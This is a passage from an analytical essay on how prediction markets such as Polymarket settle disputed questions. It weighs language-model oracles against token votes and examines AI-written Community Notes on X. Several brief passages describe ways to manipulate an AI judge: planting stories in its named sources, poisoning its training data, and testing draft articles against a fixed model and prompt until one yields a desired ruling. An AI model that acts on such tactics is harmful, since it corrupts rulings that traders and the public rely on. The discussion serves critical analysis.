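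Contracts stay open for trading during a dispute, as Chepkova (2026) notes in *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*. Yang's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, put trading in the 15 June contract at $66 million early in the dispute. The final total was $177 million. As with the suit, most of the money changed hands after the announcement that traders were meant to predict.

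American strikes on Iran began on 7 July, and Trump declared the ceasefire "over" the next day, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). He then notified Congress that military operations had resumed. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reports that each government accused the other of breaking the memorandum first, though neither had formally declared it void by mid-July. On 15 October, Polymarket's X account reported that Trump had said the conflict would end "as soon as I want it to end".

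The renewed fighting doesn't prove the ruling was wrong, because the contract was about what the two governments had agreed, and governments often break agreements they called permanent. But anyone who saw only the payout would have thought the war was over for good.

### A map of the front line in Ukraine

In late 2025, traders bet on whether Russian forces would take Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. "Yes" would win if an online map kept by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, showed Russian control of a particular intersection by the mid-November deadline.

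Around the deadline, the map briefly showed a Russian advance there, and the market paid out on "Yes". The institute later said it had removed an unauthorised edit. The news site 404 Media, which reported the episode, drew attention to the timing, but the claim that someone changed the map to win a bet remains an allegation. The institute also objected to the use of its maps to settle bets on the war, which it said it had never agreed to.

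The ruling was arguably correct under the contract's wording, since the map showed the advance, but the losers complained that the advance hadn't happened.

### Which layer failed

The table sorts the cases by what was disputed (evidence, source, meaning or burden of proof) and gives a rule that might have prevented each dispute.

| Question | Ruling | What the dispute was mainly about | A rule that might have prevented it |
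|---|---|---|---|
| Who won Venezuela's election? | González | Source | Pay out on whoever the council declares the winner |
| Did Zelensky wear a suit? | No | Meaning, and whether the press or the voters define it | Name five outlets and count how many write "suit" |
| Did the US invade Venezuela? | No | Meaning | Require troops to hold territory for 48 hours |
| Was there a permanent peace deal by 15 June? | Yes | Meaning and burden of proof | Require a published, signed text with no final agreement still to come |
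| Did Russia take the intersection? | Yes | Evidence, because the source was wrong | Require the map to show control for three days running |

Only the Ukrainian case involved false evidence. In the others, both sides had seen much the same photographs, documents and statements, so better fact-finding would not have helped much.

Contracts seem to neglect the burden of proof more than any other layer. If nobody has published a signed agreement by the deadline, cautious voters would presumably say "No", but UMA's voters gave the Iran deal the benefit of the doubt. They didn't do the same for the claim that Zelensky wore a suit, even though most of the press had called his outfit one. Each ruling may be defensible, but together they suggest that voters had no settled rule about how strong the case for "Yes" must be. That makes it hard for a loser to believe that the other side would have been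 treated the same way.

Tighter wording helps, but it often narrows the question to something other than what people care about. Manifold avoided an argument over Venezuela by asking what the council would declare, so the result didn't show who had won. Naming a single source also gives bettors a reason to try to influence that source. The map may be one example. Fortune (2026) mentions another, in which gamblers sent death threats to a journalist who had reported on an Iranian missile attack on Israel.

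These are notorious cases, so they can't show how often oracles err. A commenter on the blog post about Venezuela thought it fine for about 5% of markets to end in dispute. The blogger replied that ambiguity is far more likely in controversial cases, where a trusted answer would be most valuable. That seems right for political facts, because when a market resolves cleanly, other institutions have usually agreed on the answer already. Another commenter put Polymarket's rate of ambiguous resolutions at 1% or less, but even that would matter a lot if most of them involved contested elections and wars.

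### Prediction markets and the 2026 midterms

Traders bet far more money on official results in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Trading on Kalshi and Polymarket reached about $2.7 billion in contract face value by 4 November, according to a Pew Research Center analysis described in *Midterm trading reached $2.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket, Pew finds* (2026). Face value counts every contract at its full payout, so traders spent less than that. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reported that markets were right about the Democrats' win overall. Crilly (2026) wrote from Washington in *Four parties and a funeral* that Kalshi was calling results "early all evening" while older forecasters hesitated.

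No conflict between a payout and a certified result appears to have become public in the month after the vote. But payouts before certification may well have been routine, since American states take weeks to certify results and election contracts often rely on media calls instead. Commenters discussing the Venezuelan market assumed that the AP, Fox and NBC would decide bets on the 2024 US presidential race. This rule works well unless a network retracts a call after bets have been paid.

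The trouble in 2026 was that some people treated market odds as a ruling before any market had settled. In Los Angeles's mayoral primary in June, the odds at one stage favoured the Republican Spencer Pratt to finish second and reach the runoff. Ballots from Republican voters tend to be counted early in California, and his lead over the progressive Nithya Raman shrank as counting went on. By 6 June, traders had worked out where the count was heading, and Polymarket gave Raman a 95% chance of advancing even though Pratt still led by 28.2% to 24.9%.

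Influencers, some of them working for the prediction markets, used the earlier odds as evidence of fraud. One post with embedded Kalshi content read, "Is CA cheating to get Spencer Pratt out?" Kalshi had such posts removed for breaking its marketing policies, but similar sponsored posts linked to Polymarket seemed to stay up, according to *Kalshi Asks Influencers to Take Down Sponsored Conspiracy Posts* (Pearl, 2026). Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* quotes Dean Logan, who runs elections in Los Angeles County, describing a "whole new layer of misinformation and speculation". He said that people too easily mistake such speculation for certainty.

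Other administrators worry that people who help run an election will bet on it. *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (Levy, 2026) reported that the elections director of Delaware County, Pennsylvania, wanted poll workers and county election staff to swear not to trade on the election. Maryland's administrator planned to seek a similar oath statewide. Officials also fear that a rich partisan could bid up a candidate's odds to attract donors or persuade the other side's voters to stay home. Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, replied that in a busy market the price "will snap back" and the manipulator will lose money. That may be true of a Senate race, but it's less reassuring for a county contest with few traders.

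Charles Stewart, who runs the Election Data and Science Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks most states have checks that would stop anyone from altering a count for profit. He still expects suspicion of such tampering to give people who already doubt results "another straw to grasp at", as he put it in Michigan Public's *Kalshi attacks Wisconsin law banning election bets as 'voter suppression'* (2026). But he added that they don't need prediction markets to come up with a conspiracy theory.

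### Who gets to object

The public knows a good deal about these rulings because traders lost money on them. Aganihu had a reason to count UMA's votes wallet by wallet, and journalists could then report what he found. If a chatbot had told a million people in June that the war with Iran was permanently over, no single user would have lost enough to justify that work, and the error might have gone unrecorded.

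Money also determines who can take part. A Venezuelan voter could have argued the case on UMA's Discord or put up a deposit to challenge a proposed answer. But only token holders could vote on the final answer, and nobody had to notify or hear from the millions of people who had voted in the election.

UMA lets people vote on markets in which they hold a bet, whereas election law tends to do the opposite. A 19th-century Wisconsin law bars people from voting in a race they have bet on. When the state's election officials reminded voters of the law, a Kalshi employee accused them of "active voter suppression", Votebeat reported.

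UMA's approach makes some sense if a payout concerns only the people who bet, since they accepted the rules. It's much harder to defend once outsiders take the ruling, or even the odds, as a statement of what happened. Polymarket encouraged Venezuelans to do that. In Los Angeles, Logan's office had to answer rumours about its count that were based on the odds in a market it had no part in.

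## Would a language model rule better than token holders?

UMA's voters can bet on the questions they judge, and some do. A language model holds no bets, so several people in the prediction-market business have proposed using one to judge the questions instead.

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, details the idea in a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*. He works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in the field, and he advises blockchain projects. Under his proposal, whoever creates a market would write the resolution criteria as usual and also specify the exact model version, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult. A cryptographic record of these choices would go on the blockchain before trading opens, so that nobody could change them unnoticed. Traders who disliked the set-up could stay away. After the event, the model would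 run with that prompt, and its answer would determine who gets paid.

Hall judges any such mechanism by four criteria. It should resist manipulation, get most rulings right, let traders see in advance how it will rule, and be credibly neutral, meaning that participants can see for themselves that it doesn't favour any side. He thinks token votes do badly on neutrality because a large holder with a bet looks compromised even when voting honestly. Committees have a similar problem. In the market for credit default swaps, which pay out when a company or country defaults, major market participants vote on whether a default has happened, and critics complain of secrecy and conflicts of interest. Nobody can bribe a model, and any biases it has don't depend on who has bet what.

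The best evidence for Hall's side is probably a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025, which paid out on "Yes" although there was no deal. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that traders holding "Yes" waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office, then bombarded UMA's voters with arguments. With two minutes left, an employee announced that the answer should be "No", saw that it was too late and switched to "Yes", which won with 99%. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a proposal from a company developing its own AI oracle, instead blames a single holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens. On either account, a model with a fixed prompt would have been much harder to manipulate, because its answer wouldn't have depended on whether staff were in the office or who held the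 tokens.

### What fixing the model leaves open

Hall concedes several limits. A model can misread an article, invent a fact or apply the criteria inconsistently. Someone could plant stories in the sources listed in the prompt, especially small sources, or try to corrupt a model's training data long in advance. Traders will also find it hard to compare contracts if every market uses a different model and prompt.

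Hall answers the first problem by arguing that a model only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its known tendencies in the price. This protects traders better than it protects anyone else. Suppose traders know that a certain model tends to rule in line with official announcements. The price of a contract on a disputed election will then reflect the chance that the electoral council declares someone the winner. A newspaper reader who takes the price as the chance that the candidate really won will be misled. Hall himself complains that under a bad mechanism, prices mix the real odds with guesses about the ruling, and a predictably biased model would have the same effect.

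Fixing everything in advance also lets an attacker test draft articles on the named model and prompt until one produces a "Yes", then try to get that article published. AI companies also retire old models. If a contract opens two years before an election, its model might no longer be available when a ruling is needed, unless the creator picks one whose weights anyone can download and keep.

Alexander is interested in using models earlier, to write the rules. He thinks nearly all the notorious disputes arose from honestly ambiguous wording. One contract counted Iran's supreme leader as out of power if something prevented him from fulfilling his duties, and Alexander wonders whether half an hour stuck in a lift would qualify. Models could write out pages of such cases, though he expects trouble the first time one hallucinates. Few traders will read pages of edge cases, however, and Hall wants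 platforms to keep the mechanism out of the fine print, which exhaustive rules would make much longer.

### UMA's own bot

UMA has experimented with automating the proposal, an easier step than the vote. In June, UMA (2025) introduced the Optimistic Truth Bot, which works out an answer as a human proposer would and posts it on X. One component sends each question either to a search-based model or to a program that writes code to fetch prices and scores. Another, called the overseer, checks the result and can send it back. The bot could not settle anything, and ran alongside human proposers so that UMA could compare the two.

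After more than 3,000 markets, the bot was about 78% accurate. Its accuracy rose to 95% when UMA counted only markets that resolved to "Yes" or "No", leaving out those where the right answer was "too early" or an even split. The bot got 99.3% of sports and asset-price markets right, but only 72% of those on whether someone would say a particular word. UMA said the bot did poorly on geopolitics but gave no figure. The bot's overall score was well short of the 95% accuracy that approved human proposers still needed in November 2025, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). This comparison is a little unfair to the bot, since a human who isn't sure can leave a question to someone else.

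The bot is also not fully independent of traders. Its overseer marks an answer as unsafe if the market price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite one, according to a July post on the design (UMA, 2025). This is a sensible way to catch a faulty data feed, but it gives bettors some control over the ruling. In the market on whether Trump had spoken to Xi, the overseer would at one stage have rejected the answer that UMA's voters eventually gave, because traders were so confident in the opposite one.

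UMA measured the bot against human voters, claiming that they "always converge on the truth". Its only test of truth was the vote itself, and the minerals contract is a fairly clear counterexample to the claim.

### How often do models match the official ruling?

Other tests show the same gap between sports and politics. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that answered 1,660 questions from heavily traded Polymarket markets. It got 99.7% of the sports questions right but 84.3% of the political ones. Chainlink attributes much of the trouble to the model's difficulty in telling whether an article was written before or after the event in question. This matters less for a football match with a final score than for a negotiation that lasts months.

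Disputed markets are a harder test, and Wen, Zhou and Huang ran the most relevant one in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026). They found 558 Polymarket markets that had been disputed by October 2025, 259 of which had then reached a final ruling. Each of five models with web search answered those 259 questions three times, and the majority answer counted as that model's answer.

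| Model | Matched UMA's final ruling | Gave the same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (89.58%) | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89.19%) | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 (88.03%) | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78.38%) | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 185 (71.43%) | 86.10% |

The top three models agreed with UMA at nearly the same rate, but Qwen and Claude were more consistent than DeepSeek. Consistency isn't worth much by itself, since the search version of GPT-4o was far more consistent than the ordinary version but matched UMA less often. All five models are at least a year old and current ones are much stronger, so these scores probably understate how well a model could now read the evidence.

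The scores may also overstate how well the models would rule. Wen and colleagues told them to search only for information from before UMA's decision, but this restriction seems to have been just an instruction in the prompt, so a model that ignored it could have found the ruling. The paper doesn't report how many markets resolved to "No", so readers can't tell how well a program that always answered "No" would have scored. Many of the markets may also never have reached a vote. The sequence the paper describes as typical has only one challenge, which leads to a new proposal rather than a vote. In those cases, the models were matching a second proposal that nobody challenged.

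Politics made up 20.4% of the 558 disputed markets, but the paper doesn't report DeepSeek's agreement with UMA on political markets separately. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on 27 of the 259 markets where the two were compared. If politics made up the same share of those 259, about 53 were political, and DeepSeek's agreement on them could be anywhere from 49%, if all 27 disagreements were political, to 100%, if none were.

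Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which markets would be disputed. Four models saw only the rules and dates of 1,098 markets, half of which were later disputed. The best model, Claude, was right 57% of the time, and two did worse than chance. The paper concludes that disputes depend less on wording than on events, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation. That would be a problem for Alexander's rule-writing models, which would have to foresee such disputes. But UMA reports that more than 80% of disputes concern proposals that came too early. This can happen however well a contract is written, so the test may have been nearly impossible for reasons that have little to do with ambiguity.

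### When UMA is wrong

When a model's answer matches UMA's ruling, the model is right only if UMA was right. Suppose that UMA got 26 of the 259 cases wrong, or about 10%, and that every question had a yes-or-no answer. In those 26 cases, a model would have been right exactly when it disagreed with UMA.

DeepSeek agreed with UMA 232 times. If it shared *a* of UMA's 26 errors, it loses those *a* cases but gains the other 26 − *a*, where it disagreed and was right. Its number of correct answers is therefore

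232 − *a* + (26 − *a*) = 258 − 2*a*.

An agreement rate of 89.58% is consistent with the model being right anywhere from 206 times (79.5%), if it shared all 26 of UMA's errors, to 258 times (99.6%), if it shared none. UMA would have been right 233 times, so the model did better only if it shared 12 or fewer of those errors.

Whether a language model would rule better depends on why UMA goes wrong. If misleading news reports led voters to the wrong ruling, a model that reads the same reports would probably make the same mistake. If voters were protecting their bets, the model would have no reason to rule the same way. To find out, someone would have to grade all 259 rulings independently, and the camps would dispute the grades on questions like whether the Iran deal was "permanent".

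### Five judges, one mistake

A natural remedy for one model's errors is to ask several and take the majority. How well this works depends almost entirely on whether they make the same mistakes. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.00856,

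or 0.86%. Five copies of one model that share all their errors are wrong together 10% of the time, so the extra four add nothing.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Suppose five judges, each wrong in 10% of cases, act as a single judge in 60% of cases, chosen at random, and independently in the rest. Their majority is wrong in 10% of the first group and 0.86% of the second, which is about 6.3% of all cases. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.6. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports similar correlations, from 0.53 to 0.69, between pairs of real models.

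Kota's thesis tested three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, giving each model the same search results. Answering alone, the models agreed with Kalshi's own rulings between 81.2% and 82.4% of the time. A vote weighted by each model's stated confidence agreed 83.4% of the time, or on about 12 more questions than the best single model. Kota estimates that a vote among equally accurate judges would have reached about 91% if their errors were independent. On politics, the vote scored 79.4%, three points above the best single model. On elections, it scored 91.3%, nearly four points below the best single model, because the other two sometimes outvoted a model that agreed with Kalshi.

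One mistake the models shared concerned the burden of proof. The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The models' sources included estimates totalling roughly $825 billion, but all three models answered "No" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Kalshi's answer was "Yes". Such a cautious rule is defensible, and the models would at least apply it every time, whereas UMA's voters did not apply the same rule to the suit and the Iran deal. But nobody had chosen this rule, and a prompt that specified how strong the case for "Yes" must be would let traders see the rule before they bet.

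Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and reconsider their answers. Accuracy in this version was only 76.1%, lower than that of any model working alone. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models leading the others to abandon correct answers, but the thesis's counts don't really support that. Models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 times for the worse and 43 for the better, whereas the deliberating panel got about 80 fewer questions right than a simple majority vote of the independent models. The deliberating models were already doing worse in the first round, before they had seen each other's answers. They may have had a different prompt, which could account for much of the gap. The experiment gives no reason to think that debate helps and only weak evidence that it does harm.

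Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one statement follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth no more than about 2.6 votes. The best single model did as well as the whole panel, or better, on all three main datasets. Political disputes might produce a different figure, but models that learned from much the same news coverage seem unlikely to be more independent there. UMA's voters aren't independent either, of course, since UMA pays them to match one another.

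Disagreement among models is a useful warning. When Kota's three models split, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. When they were unanimous and highly confident, as they were on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota suggests letting models settle the unanimous, highly confident cases and sending the rest to people. This is sensible, but it would leave people with a large share of the political cases. The models disagreed on 24% of political questions, compared with 13% of sports questions.

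### Who chooses the model, the prompt and the sources?

Hall opens with Venezuela's election but doesn't work out how a model would have ruled on it. A reader commented below his essay that AI judges don't help where no authoritative source exists. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since a model could have examined the opposition's tally sheets and explained why they looked genuine. But its answer would have depended on whether the person writing the prompt asked for the official result or for who got the most votes, so that person would in effect have decided the ruling.

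Writing the prompt before the election would have helped a little, because its author wouldn't have known the result. But the author could have guessed which side a preference for official sources would favour, since most observers already thought the electoral council was close to the government. A contract can also rank its sources in advance without a model. The model would help by applying the ranking quickly, with no bet on the outcome, and by writing down its reasons.

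A model won't necessarily rule correctly if the chosen source is bad. One contract on when a US government shutdown would end relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office didn't update its site until the next day, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A model told to follow that website would have ruled against them too.

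Under Hall's plan, whoever creates the market chooses the model and prompt. On Polymarket, that is the company, whose record with AI is not encouraging. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that the site's AI-written news timelines were full of misattributed reports and references to stories that don't exist, according to CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026). A model might do better at the narrower task of ruling on one question from named sources. Still, a market's creator could try a dozen combinations of model and prompt on similar past disputes and keep the one that leans the way they want, and traders would see only that one.

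The model's developer may also have an interest in the outcome. Polymarket runs markets on which company has the best AI, and it would be awkward to settle them with a model made by one of those companies.

Somebody also has to decide what happens when the model is obviously wrong. Hall leaves this to people, who would set general rules instead of ruling case by case. But if these people can overturn a ruling, they have the final say, and traders will want to know who they are and what they have bet on.

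Gensyn proposes that token holders keep this power but need a large supermajority to use it. Call the model's error rate *ε* and the share of the vote needed to overturn it *α*. When the model is right, an attacker needs a share of *α* to force a false result. When the model is wrong, an attacker who likes the error needs only about 1 − *α* to stop honest voters from correcting it. Gensyn scores a system's vulnerability as the larger of (1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) and *εα*, which is lowest when *α* = 1 − *ε*. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.0475. If bettors can influence the first answer, as they can when a human proposes it, the best achievable score is 0.5. (Gensyn treats UMA as a simple majority vote, although UMA's rules require 65%.)

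The high threshold makes every ruling very hard to overturn, including wrong ones. If overturning a ruling takes 95% of the vote, anyone with more than 5% could keep a false one in place, and some UMA voters have more than that on their own. The formula also needs an error rate, so someone must already know which rulings were wrong. Gensyn admits that its analysis assumes a correct answer exists, and that for a question like whether Zelensky wore a suit, it's unclear whose judgement should define that answer.

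## Who gives a crowd-rated fact-check its authority when machines write it?

The social network X has a system called Community Notes, which began as a pilot in January 2021. Users write corrections to posts, and other users rate them. X shows a correction to everybody only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that notes by users would replace professional fact-checkers on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States. Its version uses X's published algorithm, according to *The trust-consensus paradox*, a study by de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. Lost trust was a large part of Meta's stated reason. *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, an interview study with 29 professional fact-checkers, lists the usual justifications for such moves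 as declining public trust in fact-checkers, alleged political bias, excessive enforcement and the sheer volume of posts. One of the fact-checkers interviewed called community notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented".

Professional fact-checkers who belong to the International Fact-Checking Network commit to non-partisanship, transparent methods and open corrections. A community note's writer uses a pseudonym, and readers can't see the writer's expertise or motives. Any authority the note has presumably comes from the people who rated it.

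### How the bridging algorithm works

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then runs a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards agreement across the usual divides. It fits one equation to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system infers raters' viewpoints from patterns in their ratings, without being told who is left-wing or right-wing. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared the inferred viewpoints with the politicians people follow on X and found that these viewpoints tracked the main political divide in all 13 countries studied.

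The last term accounts for the support a note gets because raters share its viewpoint. Any support that a shared viewpoint doesn't explain counts toward the note's helpfulness score, which had to reach 0.40 in the original design. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the threshold is still 0.40, but the note's viewpoint score must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must meet other conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings over unhelpful ones.

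Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, no rater is unusually lenient or harsh, and the two camps have viewpoints of −1 and +1. If the first camp rates a note 0.9 and the second rates it 0.1, the note's helpfulness *h* and viewpoint *v* must satisfy

0.3 + *h* − *v* = 0.9 and 0.3 + *h* + *v* = 0.1,

which gives *h* = 0.2 and *v* = −0.4. The note stays hidden. The table adds three other notes.

| First camp's rating | Second camp's rating | Helpfulness | Does X show it? |
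|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.35 | No |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | Yes, just |

A large majority can't get a note approved on its own. If 90 of 100 raters belonged to the first camp, the note in the top row would have a plain average of 0.82, slightly higher than that of the note both camps liked, but its helpfulness would still be 0.2. The bottom rows show that even if everyone in one camp finds a note helpful, the other camp's average must reach 0.4.

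This example leaves out regularisation, a penalty that pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine neutral ratings to every note. With the penalty, the note that both camps rated 0.8 would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty protects against flukes and small groups of friends, but it also hides notes that haven't attracted attention. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that met every main condition except the helpfulness threshold, and about a third of them would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings of the same quality.

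X labels neglected notes "Needs More Ratings". R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* points out that X gives the same label to notes with dozens of ratings that it holds back because their support comes mostly from one side. Readers can't tell from the label whether raters ignored a note or opposing camps disagreed about it.

### What one camp can keep hidden

The algorithm never asks whether a note is true. If one side consistently rejects a true note, X won't show it.

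X shows election-related notes less often than other notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed 1.9 million notes written up to March 2025. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X showed 6.9% of election-related notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. The gap was smaller in Britain (8.2% against 10.9%), France (12.8% against 16.8%) and Germany (8.6% against 11.9%). X showed 39% of notes that reported scams, frauds and impersonation.

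These rates don't prove that X hid true notes, since people may simply write worse notes during an election. Better evidence comes from de la Fuente and colleagues, who reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 US elections that received the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, yet only two of those were published. The posts left uncorrected included false claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The sample is small, though, and the people who voted those notes down would probably not accept the institute's analysts as judges either.

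Notes that do become visible often appear late. In the institute's data for the year to March 2025, the median delay between a post and its visible note was 15.6 hours. The delay was longer for a set of 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which together had more than 111 million views. Only 10% of them got a visible note, after a median of 46 hours. Roughly 80% of a post's engagement has typically happened by the time a note appears, according to research Laprevotte cites.

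A camp can also try to remove a note after it appears, because its status can still change for two weeks. One influencer with over 100,000 followers asked their followers to vote down a note on a post calling Hurricane Milton a "manufactured weather event". Unhelpful ratings surged within the hour and the note disappeared. CJR's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a similar appeal to more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, after which a note lost its helpful status within about a day. The timing in both cases suggests that the appeals had an effect, but ratings can fall for other reasons.

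When the algorithm hides a note, readers see an ordinary post with no correction. Some will take that as a sign that nobody found anything wrong, even though hiding a note isn't a ruling that the post is true. In effect, the algorithm puts the whole burden of proof on the correction and lets the political side embarrassed by the correction help decide whether it has met that burden.

People may trust the system partly because it rarely shows notes on controversial posts. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that confidence in the programme could fall if X showed such notes more often. They don't test this directly, but it's plausible, because people have little reason to resent a system that rarely rules on the questions they fight about. If so, its popularity is weak evidence that they would accept its ruling on a disputed election.

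### X lets machines write notes

On 1 July 2025, X announced that software could propose notes. Its slogan, reported in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), was "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." The argument behind the slogan had appeared in June in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that both people and language models should write notes but only people should rate them. The paper argued that trust in the system comes "not from who drafts the notes, but from who evaluates them". Three of its nine authors worked on Community Notes at X.

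If that's right, a machine-written note would have the same authority as any other, because the same people would have approved it. The number of notes machines write would hardly matter. Li and colleagues did see risks. Models that learn to win helpful ratings may become good at writing notes that persuade people without being true. Human writers may lose interest, and too many notes may overwhelm the raters.

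X admits an AI writer after automatically checking its 50 most recent notes for working links, abusive language and opinion. The writer's daily quota then depends on its hit rate, which is roughly the share of its notes that X shows minus the share that raters reject. A writer with a hit rate of 7% can post about 29 notes a day, while one with 20% can post up to 500.

### How raters judge the machines

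In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026), who had both worked on the designers' paper, ran a field test on X. From November 2025 to January 2026, their system used Grok, the chatbot built into X, for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for writing. It posted 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

Raters liked the AI notes better on average, but the size of the advantage depended on their politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker's main model, which treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, implies that raters far enough to the right scored the AI notes lower. The paper's summary, that AI notes got more positive ratings "across the political spectrum", is true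 of the broad groups but leaves out this difference, which matters for a system that relies on agreement between camps.

The AI notes' advantage was also modest. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties. The AI note won 15.8% and the human note 13.2%.

X nonetheless showed 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human note came first about two-thirds of the time and collected more ratings. Regularisation then held down the scores of the later notes, which had fewer ratings. Among raters who had scored every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would have been shown was not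 statistically significant.

R Street, a free-market think tank, got the opposite result for the share of notes shown. It uses its study to make policy recommendations, but anyone can check its numbers against X's public data. Of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of those written by AI and 8.9% of those written by humans. For notes on politics, the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%. R Street takes this as a sign that AI can help bring corrections to contested topics where human writers struggle.

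Much of this gap probably comes from which posts people and machines write about. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while humans can write about any post. On the posts in Li and Bakker's test, human notes succeeded 18% of the time, the same rate as the AI notes R Street counted. R Street's human total also includes notes arguing that a post is not misleading, which X doesn't intend to display. These made up 17.6% of human notes, and if X showed none of them, excluding them would raise the human success rate to 10.8%.

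De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found a narrower gap. From February to early May 2026, 14.1% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human notes. This comparison has the same weakness, because the two groups wrote about different posts.

Raters' one persistent complaint about AI notes is that many are unnecessary. In R Street's data, half of the unhelpful ratings for AI notes gave this reason. The notes were often accurate but did not address what the post was claiming. Some corrected jokes, and another correctly stated that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, although the post was about what people had discussed there.

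These studies all rely on raters' opinions, and none independently checked whether the AI notes were true. Earlier research found 97% of a sample of notes on Covid vaccines accurate, but it predates AI-written notes and covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. If models have learned to write persuasive falsehoods, we would expect their false notes to get high helpfulness scores too.

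### The platform becomes the largest writer

In autumn 2025, Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* reported that an AI account named "zesty walnut grackle" had 174 helpful notes, compared with 105 for the most successful human. Indicator later reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described the people behind such accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

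In June 2026, the largest writer of Community Notes was X's own AI system, the Community Writer. SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, runs it through several accounts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors all work at SpaceXAI, describes the system. Between 2 and 29 June, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed. Its displayed notes received 55% of all views of visible notes. SpaceXAI presumably ran some of the eight accounts that Indicator counted in May.

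SpaceXAI has taken some care not to favour itself. Its Community Writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers, faces the same quota and needs the same human ratings. The code is open, so outsiders can inspect the prompts. But the company also sets the quota, runs the lists of posts that AI writers can see and maintains the scoring algorithm. Because it both makes the rules and writes most of the visible corrections, its position is very different from that of a company that only hosts a debate among its users.

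Human rating does little to control which posts get checked. Users have some say, since a post reaches the AI writers when people request a note or ask Grok whether it's true. The Community Writer then predicts which of these posts are likely to get a successful note. It discards 83% of the posts on the largest list, including about a quarter of those where a human note later succeeded.

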